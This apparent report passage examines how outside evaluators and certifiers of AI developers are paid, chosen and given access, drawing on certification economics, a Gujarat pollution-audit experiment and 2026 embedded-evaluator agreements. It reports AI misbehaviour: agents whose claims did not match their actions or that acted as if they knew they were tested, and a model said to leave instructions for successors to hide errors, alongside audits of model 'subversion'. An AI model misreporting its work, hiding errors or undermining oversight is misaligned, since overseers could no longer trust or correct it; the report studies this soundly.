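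In June 2026, the Singapore and Korean institutes went further in separating an agent's behaviour from the quirks of a particular test. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three AI agents would expose sensitive information while trying to do what a user had asked, with no attacker involved. The agents were given 12 routine office and personal tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival or handling a refund. The institutes agreed on the tasks, the main features of the software around the agents, and the scoring criteria. Each then built its own test environment to see whether using a different environment affected the findings.

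Some of the differences were substantial. An AI model played the user in both environments, but in Korea's the agent had to call the user as a tool, while Singapore's software alternated between agent and user. Baek and colleagues kept such differences deliberately. A quirk of one team's software is unlikely to explain why an agent leaks passwords in both environments. If the agent leaks them in only one, the teams have reason to look for such a quirk before blaming the agent.

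The institutes tried to reduce disagreements over scoring by using 5 to 15 narrow yes-or-no criteria for each task. For instance, they would ask whether an email disclosed any API keys, the codes that give software access to a service, rather than whether it disclosed "sensitive information". An agent that fails to send an email can't leak anything in it, so when an agent never reached the risky step, they marked the criterion as not applicable and left it out of the safety score.

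This rule can make scores from two environments hard to compare. Suppose a task has ten safety criteria. In one environment, the agent gets far enough for all ten to apply and meets eight, so its safety score is 80 per cent. In the other, it gets stuck early, and only four criteria apply. It meets all four and scores 100 per cent, so it looks safer in the environment where it did worse on the task. Baek and colleagues therefore also track how often criteria do not apply. A certificate based on such a test should include that figure, so that readers can tell when a high safety score could be due to the agent getting stuck early.

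None of the three agents handled every scenario fully correctly and safely. Agents often completed a task while reading information they did not need, or sending it to the wrong people. The reviewers also found agents whose claims did not match their actions, agents that behaved as if they knew they were in a simulation, simulated users that swapped roles with the agent, and gaps in how the AI judges interpreted the results. A conclusion as broad as "no agent was fully safe" can hold in both environments despite such problems. A and B would need closer agreement, because a model whose true score is near the threshold could pass with one institute and fail with the other.

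If institutes can achieve that agreement, joint testing may help with trust as well as accuracy. A might trust only its own country's institute, and B only another's. If both institutes test both models and get the same results, each company can rely on the institute it trusts. Each also has good reason to think the other is convinced, which a certificate from a single institute would not provide. The institutes would have to run their tests independently, because A would gain nothing from a second signature on the same work.

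The network of AI Safety Institutes has since turned increasingly to shared standards. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that, after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members confirmed a mandate centred on measurement and evaluation and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes its first guidance for outside evaluators, completed around the time of a meeting in Seoul. To make evaluations comparable, the guidance covers how evaluators generate a model's answers, including the settings they use, and how they score those answers.

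Making results comparable has a drawback here too, because publishing a test in full can make it less useful. The Canadian institute argues, in UK AISI's summary, that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as biological or cyber datasets, that could help malicious actors or end up in training data. Outsiders could then check that two evaluators followed the same method, but not that they asked the same questions. The network planned to work next on further guidance, particularly for testing agents.

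### How much each arrangement made known

Anthropic and OpenAI could publish detailed findings about each other partly because they tested models that any customer could use. METR saw much more but, under its agreements, published less about each company. None of these arrangements gave one developer a separate result for another's best internal model, with the other developer aware that the first had it.

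| Arrangement | What a developer learned about a rival | What the rival knew about this | What became public | Level of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other (2025) | How the rival's released models behaved in the developer's own tests | The findings, which the companies exchanged before publication | Both companies' findings | Close to common knowledge of the findings, but only for released models |
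| METR's pilot with four developers (2026) | A limit on what agents inside the four companies could do | That the developer could read the public report, but not what its private report contained | A finding about the industry | Close to common knowledge of the industry finding; detailed results stayed between each company and METR |
| Government institutes' joint exercises (2025–2026) | How some models or agents did in tests meant mainly to improve methods | That the developer could read the same reports | Methods and general findings | Public knowledge of methods and findings, with no verdict on a developer's internal models |

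## Who pays, chooses and licenses the certifier

A certificate can reassure A only if the certifier reports what it found. But a certifier may earn more by revealing less than it knows, and if the developer pays it, it may pass a model that failed.

### Why a certifier may reveal almost nothing

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies certifiers who learn what a seller knows and then choose how much to tell buyers. It shows that, in a class of markets, a certifier without competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard.

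Suppose B sells access to its model and knows how safe the model is, but its customers don't. The model's value to them depends on its safety and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The certifier can test models at no cost and charges every developer the same fee, p.

If the certifier publishes exact scores and charges a fee p, only developers with scores above 2p will pay. The rest have an average score of p, so a developer with a score of exactly 2p gets p, net of any fee, whether or not it buys a certificate. The certifier earns p(1 − 2p) on average, which peaks at 1/8 when the fee is 1/4.

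The certifier could instead give an identical certificate to every developer that pays, whatever its score. If customers assume the worst about any developer without one, they will pay nothing for an uncertified model and 1/2, the average value, for a certified one. Every developer will then pay a fee of almost 1/2. The certifier earns four times as much as before from a certificate that contains no information. Customers pay what certified models are worth on average, so they aren't fooled.

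A minimal standard becomes useful when some models do more harm than good. Suppose models' values are spread evenly from −1 to 1. If the certifier passes everyone, certified models are worth 0 on average and nobody will pay for them. If it passes only models with values above t, it can earn (1 − t²)/4 on average, which is highest when t is 0, so it sets the standard where a model is just worth using. A developer deciding whether to postpone a training run may need a much stricter standard, so it should not let the certifier choose the threshold.

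How the certifier charges can also affect how much it reveals. *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that a certifier can earn just as much by revealing everything if its fee can depend on the result. In the first example, it could charge each developer its own score and again earn 1/2 on average. To earn that with a flat fee, it has to group good and bad models together, because a developer with a low score won't pay 1/2 to have that score published.

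After the 2007–2009 financial crisis, reformers proposed flat, up-front fees for credit rating agencies, because fees that depend on the rating encourage agencies to inflate it. Pollrich and Strausz's result suggests that this reform could make ratings vaguer. A rule requiring flat fees should therefore also specify what the certifier must report.

Even with a flat fee, a certifier can sometimes earn more by revealing results than by keeping them secret. If B must pay before it knows its score, it will base what it is willing to pay on the average result it expects. According to *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020), the certifier can then earn the most with a fully revealing test and a high testing fee, if buyers assume the worst when B doesn't disclose its score. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

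Certifiers that give a pass or fail often keep the details to themselves. Underwriters Laboratory, for example, typically treats exact test results as confidential (*Coarse Grades*). One advantage of this, according to *Opacity and honest certification* (2013), is that nobody has a reason to bribe a certifier whose certificate reveals nothing. But such a certificate also gives developers no reason to make their models safer.

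### When reputation keeps a certifier honest

A certifier that publishes scores might accept money to publish a false one. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) works out when a certifier's fear of losing its reputation would prevent this. The market is like the first example, with a new seller in each period. Buyers learn the true quality after using the product, and nobody trusts a certifier again once one of its certificates turns out to be false.

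A developer with a poor model gets p without a certificate and 1 with a false perfect score, so it will pay a bribe of up to 1 − p. Let λ be what each unit of the bribe is worth to the certifier. It is less than 1 if the bribe takes a roundabout form, such as other business. Let c be the cost of an honest test, and δ the present value of one unit of profit in the next period. The certifier stays honest if

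δ/(1 − δ) × (1 − 2p)(p − c) ≥ λ(1 − p).

The left side is the value of all the honest business the certifier would lose by taking the bribe, and the right side is its gain from the bribe. If tests cost nothing, with λ = 1 and a fee of 1/4, honest business brings in 1/8 per period and the bribe is worth 3/4. To stay honest, the certifier must therefore value its future business at six periods' profit or more. Strausz finds that charging more than the most profitable fee can make honesty easier to sustain, because it reduces the largest bribe developers will pay. A very low fee is a bad sign, since the certifier then has little to lose.

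The condition assumes that customers always discover a false certificate. If they discovered only one in ten, the certifier's future business would have to be worth sixty periods' profit to meet the condition. Customers soon notice if a certifier has overstated a model's programming ability, but if it has wrongly certified that a model would not escape human control, they may find out only through an accident, or never.

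Competition also makes honesty harder. If four certifiers shared the market equally, each would have a quarter as much future business to lose but could still collect the same bribe, so the future would have to be worth 24 periods' profit at the same fee. Strausz concludes that honest certification tends towards monopoly. By the same reasoning, an outside certifier can be more trustworthy than a developer vouching for itself, because lying for one developer would lose it the business of all of them. With free tests and λ equal to 1, it has this advantage when there are at least three developers.

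In Strausz's model, a certifier that refuses a bribe loses only the bribe. In practice, a developer that dislikes an honest result can also take its future business elsewhere, and if there are only a few developers, each may provide a large part of a certifier's income.

Credit ratings show how this can go wrong, since the companies that issue debt pay for its rating and can choose among agencies. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009) find that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings when more investors take ratings at face value, or when the agencies expect to lose less from a damaged reputation. They also find that a market with two agencies is less efficient than a market with one, if rating policy is the same in both, because issuers buy only the more favourable rating.

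Shopping for results does damage even if every certifier is honest, just as repeating one test and publishing only the best run does. Bolton and colleagues recommend that issuers pay before an agency proposes a rating, and that the law require disclosure of every rating an agency produces. The same disclosure rule would require developers to publish every certifier's verdict, including unfavorable ones.

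### The Gujarat experiment

The best field evidence on certifiers' incentives comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996, the state's High Court introduced annual environmental audits for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to get a new licence every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and said auditors could lose their licences for filing inaccurate reports.

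The audits were still unreliable. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Working with the state regulator, Duflo and colleagues took 473 plants and randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years from 2009. It had four parts:

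- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned to it at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. These "back-checks" usually came within a couple of weeks, without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

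Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at plants under the old system, so Duflo and colleagues could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. The auditors reported 73 per cent of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, but only 19 per cent of the back-checks fell in that range. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

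The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the whole improvement. Some misreporting continued, since auditors under the new system still placed 39 per cent of plants just within the particle limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

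The experiment's reduction in false reports would have made a report of compliance much more reliable. Under the old system, the back-checks found about 56 per cent of readings within the limits. Assuming auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, a report of compliance was correct about 66 per cent of the time. With fewer false reports, that would have risen to about 91 per cent.

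In the assurance game, A needed to be 60 per cent sure that both companies had passed and that B would hold back. If A had passed and B's certificate were 66 per cent reliable, A would have to be about 91 per cent sure that B would hold back after a genuine pass. If the certificate were 91 per cent reliable, A would have to be only about 66 per cent sure.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and the effect falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the highest readings are capped. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and among the worst polluters.

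Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for readings below 1.5 times the limit. More honest reports therefore gave the dirtiest plants the most reason to clean up.

The four parts were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests they had an effect of their own. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. If a fund pays the auditors but plants still choose them, plants can look for lenient ones. Without back-checks, plants can bribe the auditors assigned to them. Over a longer period, the back-checkers might also have begun to collude with the auditors.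 According to 3ie, which helped fund the research, the regulator adopted random assignment and accuracy checks in January 2015.

### What carries over to AI

The experiment shows that the same auditors can behave very differently depending on who chooses, pays and checks them. Developers therefore can't make a certificate credible just by hiring people with a good reputation. A similar cluster of results just within the limit could also be a warning sign in AI, if developers published enough scores.

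Random assignment would be harder because AI has far fewer suitable evaluators than Gujarat had audit firms, 42 of which took part in the first year and 34 in the second. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that few people have the necessary mix of technical and governance knowledge, and that the companies they would audit often lure them away with lucrative offers. If only two or three organisations could run a particular evaluation, choosing one at random would change little, because each would still need to stay on good terms with every developer.

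Back-checks work when two competent people measuring the same thing should get the same answer, which is often not true in AI. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively. Even METR and Anthropic disagreed over the early-warning threshold. A bonus for agreeing with a second evaluator could therefore reward conventional judgements rather than accurate ones. Having a second team rerun the same test on the same saved model would be easier. That would expose invented scores, which were the main problem in Gujarat, but not a badly designed test.

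AI developers can usually refuse an evaluator or rush one, whereas a plant in Gujarat that failed to submit an audit could face closure and lose its water and electricity, though some plants took that risk. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Paying evaluators from a central fund would not give them more time.

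Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish the worst plants. If a rival developer reads the certificate instead, its main response to B's failure is to go ahead with its own training run. This may deter B, but it also adds to the danger both companies wanted to avoid.

The 20 per cent chance of a back-check in the experiment was public knowledge, and this would be easy to copy. If developers publicly agreed on similar rules for all their certifiers, A would know what incentives B's certifier had, and B would know that A knew.

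### Who pays the evaluators in 2026

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest because, according to NPR, it takes no payment from AI companies apart from access to unreleased models and some free computing power. METR discloses that these benefits give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Tom's Guide reports that METR's recent review of Claude Opus 5.5 was unpaid, and that Anthropic could suggest edits to the summary but METR approved the final text. Lizzeri's explanation for why certifiers are vague, that vagueness earns them more, does not apply to METR because it is a non-profit. But developers can stop giving METR access, much as a client can stop paying an auditor.

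Anthropic chose a more conventional arrangement in mid-September 2026, when it named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it directly. The two companies also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, and Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to other businesses. NPR found no mention of a possible conflict of interest in the companies' press releases. A rival reading a favourable report on Anthropic would have to consider these ties, although they don't show that Accenture would soften a finding.

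On 18 September, an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), set out terms that would rule out this kind of relationship. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It has five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent. Developers should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what they find.
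- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, with limited redactions.
- Developers should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators should be confident that their funding will continue.
- Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of a developer's own highly privileged employees.

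Strausz gives a reason to doubt the rule against other business. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 separated auditing from consulting, because Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also sold it consulting services. Strausz argues that this separation may make capture more likely, since it reduces the profits an auditor would lose if caught lying.

That argument is stronger where outsiders usually discover false reports. A client can also punish an honest auditor by withdrawing its other business. In AI, outsiders may never discover that a pass was false, but the developer will always know about an unfavourable report. The Forum's rule therefore seems right for now.

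The ban on payments that depend on findings also seems right, although Pollrich and Strausz's result implies that a commercial evaluator paid a flat fee may prefer to say less. The Forum's transparency condition would help prevent this.

### Other ways to pay and qualify evaluators

Evaluators who refuse direct payment from developers need another source of funding. Philanthropy has provided some, but Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, consider it unpredictable and insufficient. They propose that the leading companies pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, that was roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. Evaluators would have to stop assessing a company after a set period.

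This plan would provide roughly the first two parts of the Gujarat system. Koivula and Tlaie also want approved evaluation methods, a protected channel for reporting interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. They mention the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks important work, but nothing as specific as random back-checks. The evidence from Gujarat suggests adding back-checks, at least for results that a second team can reproduce. The fund would also need protection from its contributors, because a large developer might influence the choice of evaluators by threatening to withdraw.

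Insurers could pay instead. Kahn reports that AVERI, a non-profit founded by Miles Brundage, launched in January 2026 to promote AI auditing but does not plan to conduct audits itself. By then it had raised $7.5 million, and its donors included an AI insurance company and current and former employees of leading AI developers. Brundage expects that insurers, investors and large customers may demand audits.

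An insurer that must pay for accidents has good reason to want accurate results. But it cares mainly about the losses it covers, which may be only a small part of the harm from a model that escapes control. It also has no obvious reason to share the results with its client's rivals.

Someone also has to decide who is qualified to audit AI developers and what counts as a proper audit. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, think that industry-led standards lack credibility and fixed rules soon go out of date. They argue that a standard written for ChatGPT at its launch in 2022 would have been completely insufficient by the end of 2023. They propose a permanent board that would keep revising audit standards, as independent bodies do in accounting, aviation and nuclear power. It would examine how companies develop their models as well as the finished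 products.

A standards board could help A and B understand each other's certificates by making certificates from different evaluators easier to compare. Evaluators would still need to be paid and selected independently. Gujarat's auditors followed a standard report format and had to meet technical requirements, but many invented their results.

### What the law requires

In the autumn of 2026, NPR reported that no law yet required outside evaluations of AI models. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits, but only from 2028. Developers deciding on training runs before then would still depend on voluntary arrangements.

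Two Californian bills from 2025 address who may certify. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify developers. If developers could choose among those bodies, they might look for the most lenient, as debt issuers can with rating agencies. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. A register would make it easier to exclude dishonest auditors, but Gujarat's old system also had licensed auditors, and it failed while the plants they audited chose and paid them.

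The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but, according to NPR, does not require it. The Act's code of practice for general-purpose models, which offers developers one way to comply, is more demanding. Koivula and Tlaie note that the code specifies when developers need an independent assessment. Kahn writes that developers of models with "systemic risks" must give outside evaluators free access for testing. The developer appoints the evaluator and reports on the model to the EU's AI Office rather than to its rivals.

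Kahn also mentions the Act's separate "conformity assessments" for high-risk uses of AI, such as decisions about loans and medical care. These concern particular applications, so A would learn little from them about whether B's best internal model was dangerous.

The White House accord of 29 September covers more of the companies that matter to a joint pause, but it is voluntary. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it, pledging to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. Tom's Guide points out that the companies still have considerable control over which risks outsiders investigate, what they can see and what reaches the public.

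As NPR describes the pledge, a company could apparently keep it by choosing and paying its own auditor and showing the report only to its own board. Its rivals would not learn the result, though they could infer something from its silence if it had announced the audit in advance.

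## What an outside auditor may see and publish

Even an honest auditor can mislead A if it saw too little of B, or if B made it leave out too much. In the autumn of 2026, developers and evaluators argued over how much auditors should be allowed to see and publish.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. They call the lowest, AAL-1, the peak of practice in January 2026. The highest, AAL-4, would let an auditor rule out significant deception but is not yet feasible. At AAL-1, the auditor can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, it sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

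Two companies that thoroughly distrusted each other would want AAL-4, because at any lower level A could suspect B of having staged what the auditor saw. But A doesn't need certainty to hold back. Suppose A has passed, an auditor certifies B, and A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B deceived the auditor. If B would hold back 95 per cent of the time after a genuine pass, A should put the probability that B is safe and waiting at about 0.86, well above the 3/5 that A needed in the assurance game. A should then hold back unless it would lose more than about six times as much by waiting alone as it would gain from a joint pause.

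Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, governance records, staff interviews and compute allocation (how a company divides its computing power among projects). Compute records may be especially useful to a rival because they could reveal a large training run that B had not mentioned. To protect secrets, a company could show some material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or have an AI system summarise it.

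Auditors also need time. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, they planned to spend two days. According to The Indian Express, they spent six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. A two-day investigation would have relied on incomplete data. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that the researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

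An audit's findings can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. Between periodic deep audits, auditors would review major releases and serious incidents, and software would monitor whatever changes fastest. For A, the most useful condition would be that B has not finished training a stronger model since the audit.

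### Auditing a claim

Apollo Research's principles recommend claim-based audits, in which the auditor tests the developer's own claims and lists what it could not check. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI applies this approach to "subversion", which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as models undermining the mechanisms that keep them or their successors aligned or under control. OpenAI had already found behavior of this kind in GPT-5.6 Sol, which began leaving instructions during its training for future versions of itself to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

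The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

A single clear attempt at subversion in OpenAI's logs would falsify the third claim. Verifying the claim is much harder, because an auditor that finds no attempts must also show that the logs are complete and that it would have recognised an attempt. The third claim therefore depends partly on the fourth, since a clean log would be weak evidence if a model could plan subversion without leaving a trace in its reasoning. An auditor that cannot resolve the fourth claim should say so beside its finding on the third.

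An auditor needs more than the finished model to check such claims. Apollo Research argues that outsiders should assess whole training runs, including intermediate checkpoints, the tasks and rewards used in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs. A rival would want to know about those responses because a developer that saw subversion in training might remove only its visible signs.

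The main weakness of a claim-based audit is that a developer can choose only claims it expects the auditor to confirm. B might offer five well-supported claims and none about the model that worries its own staff. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own criteria, not only validate the approach a company has selected. If A and B used audits to support a joint pause, they could agree beforehand on a list of claims both would make. Neither could then avoid a difficult question by omitting a claim, because the omission would be obvious.

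### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks that followed said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly progressed. Anthropic said the sources' description did not fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew would control their conclusions and what they published, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

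The companies worried that embedded evaluators might carry secrets to competitors. One proposal was to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make it harder for A and B to get a comparison from someone who had seen inside both. METR has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so under such a rule it would have to send different people to each.

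Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing what they cover. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

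METR's access is the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can challenge. A rival should therefore check an evaluator's tier before relying on its report, since Anthropic may have refused to let a lowest-tier evaluator publish an unfavourable report.

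OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Their terms differ. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, while Apollo has four months to investigate the models themselves.

| Developer and evaluator | Task and access | Main limits |
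|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Independent assessment of models, risks and practices, with employee-like access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; narrow redactions |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Six people for four months; code, training data, monitoring records and model checkpoints | Agreed claims, models and periods; only staff whom OpenAI authorises; redaction of confidential evidence |
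| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One run only; a second, broader assessment not yet settled |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks on OpenAI's alignment tests, with some unreleased models | Only pre-approved models, documents and staff; no public results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Analysis of model internals during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

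Under the terms of Apollo's agreement that thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms help most when evidence is confidential or embarrassing but not both. However, someone who had dealt with the laboratories told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. OpenAI could then legitimately cite confidentiality to remove evidence that it also had a selfish reason to hide.

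The limits on conversations with staff may matter more. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. A rival would have reason to be suspicious, though OpenAI might have declined because it could not confirm what the engineer said.

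According to Boise State Public Radio, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who is not on OpenAI's approved list. An employee who isn't on the list therefore can't quietly report a problem through Apollo. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

### Does OpenAI's programme keep its promise?

In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Critics point out that employees can read internal messages and don't normally need permission to talk to one another. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors has access to its internal Slack, and that only two seem able to talk to employees. She thinks interviews matter because staff can tell outsiders what they are missing. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI often approves individual members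 of the assessors' teams and can set different terms for each organisation. thezvi calls the assessments valuable but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. It told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said that assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

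The critics are right that METR does not have employee-like access. A narrow assessment could still be useful to a rival if it covered the right thing, and METR's nearly does. It examines OpenAI's largest run of this kind, and METR can set its own priorities within that run. But a rival would also want to know about problems outside what OpenAI chose to have examined. Evaluators are more likely to find those if they can read messages and talk to people freely.

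Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also criticised the terms. All three had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation. According to thezvi, the stated reason for dismissing them was that they had improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration. The researchers say the new arrangements make it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden, and they see them as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls seeing auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they had to, when Altman had already promised so much more.

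thezvi warns that the dismissals, justified or not, may discourage others from talking. Staff who saw colleagues dismissed over sharing information may be guarded even in interviews that OpenAI has approved. An auditor could report how many people it interviewed, but would struggle to tell what the interviewees had left out.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI is accelerating AI research at Anthropic. The assessment began well before the embedded-evaluator programme and remained separate from it. METR had deep access but limited freedom to publish its evidence, because the terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information. The October agreement gives Anthropic a much narrower right to redact.

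METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's summary of its access, which included test scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, computing budgets, internal staff surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. Two Anthropic researchers who knew the subject especially well met frequently with METR. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information altogether.

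METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's own index of test scores gave an estimate of 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the figure at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

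METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae, METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. In informal polls, staff had estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and faster individual work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its view had changed several times as more detailed information arrived.

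Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's full report of about 100 pages. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but said it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what they covered. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for those who saw it.

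Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He said METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions, and that many of them matched his. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

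This defence is plausible, since a method that doubles one company's pace could do the same for others. Some redactions may still have been unnecessary, but outsiders can't judge that without seeing the material. METR's access did help correct the public record. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version put it below a factor of two, while the private version treated a factor above two as plausible.

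### What a rival can infer

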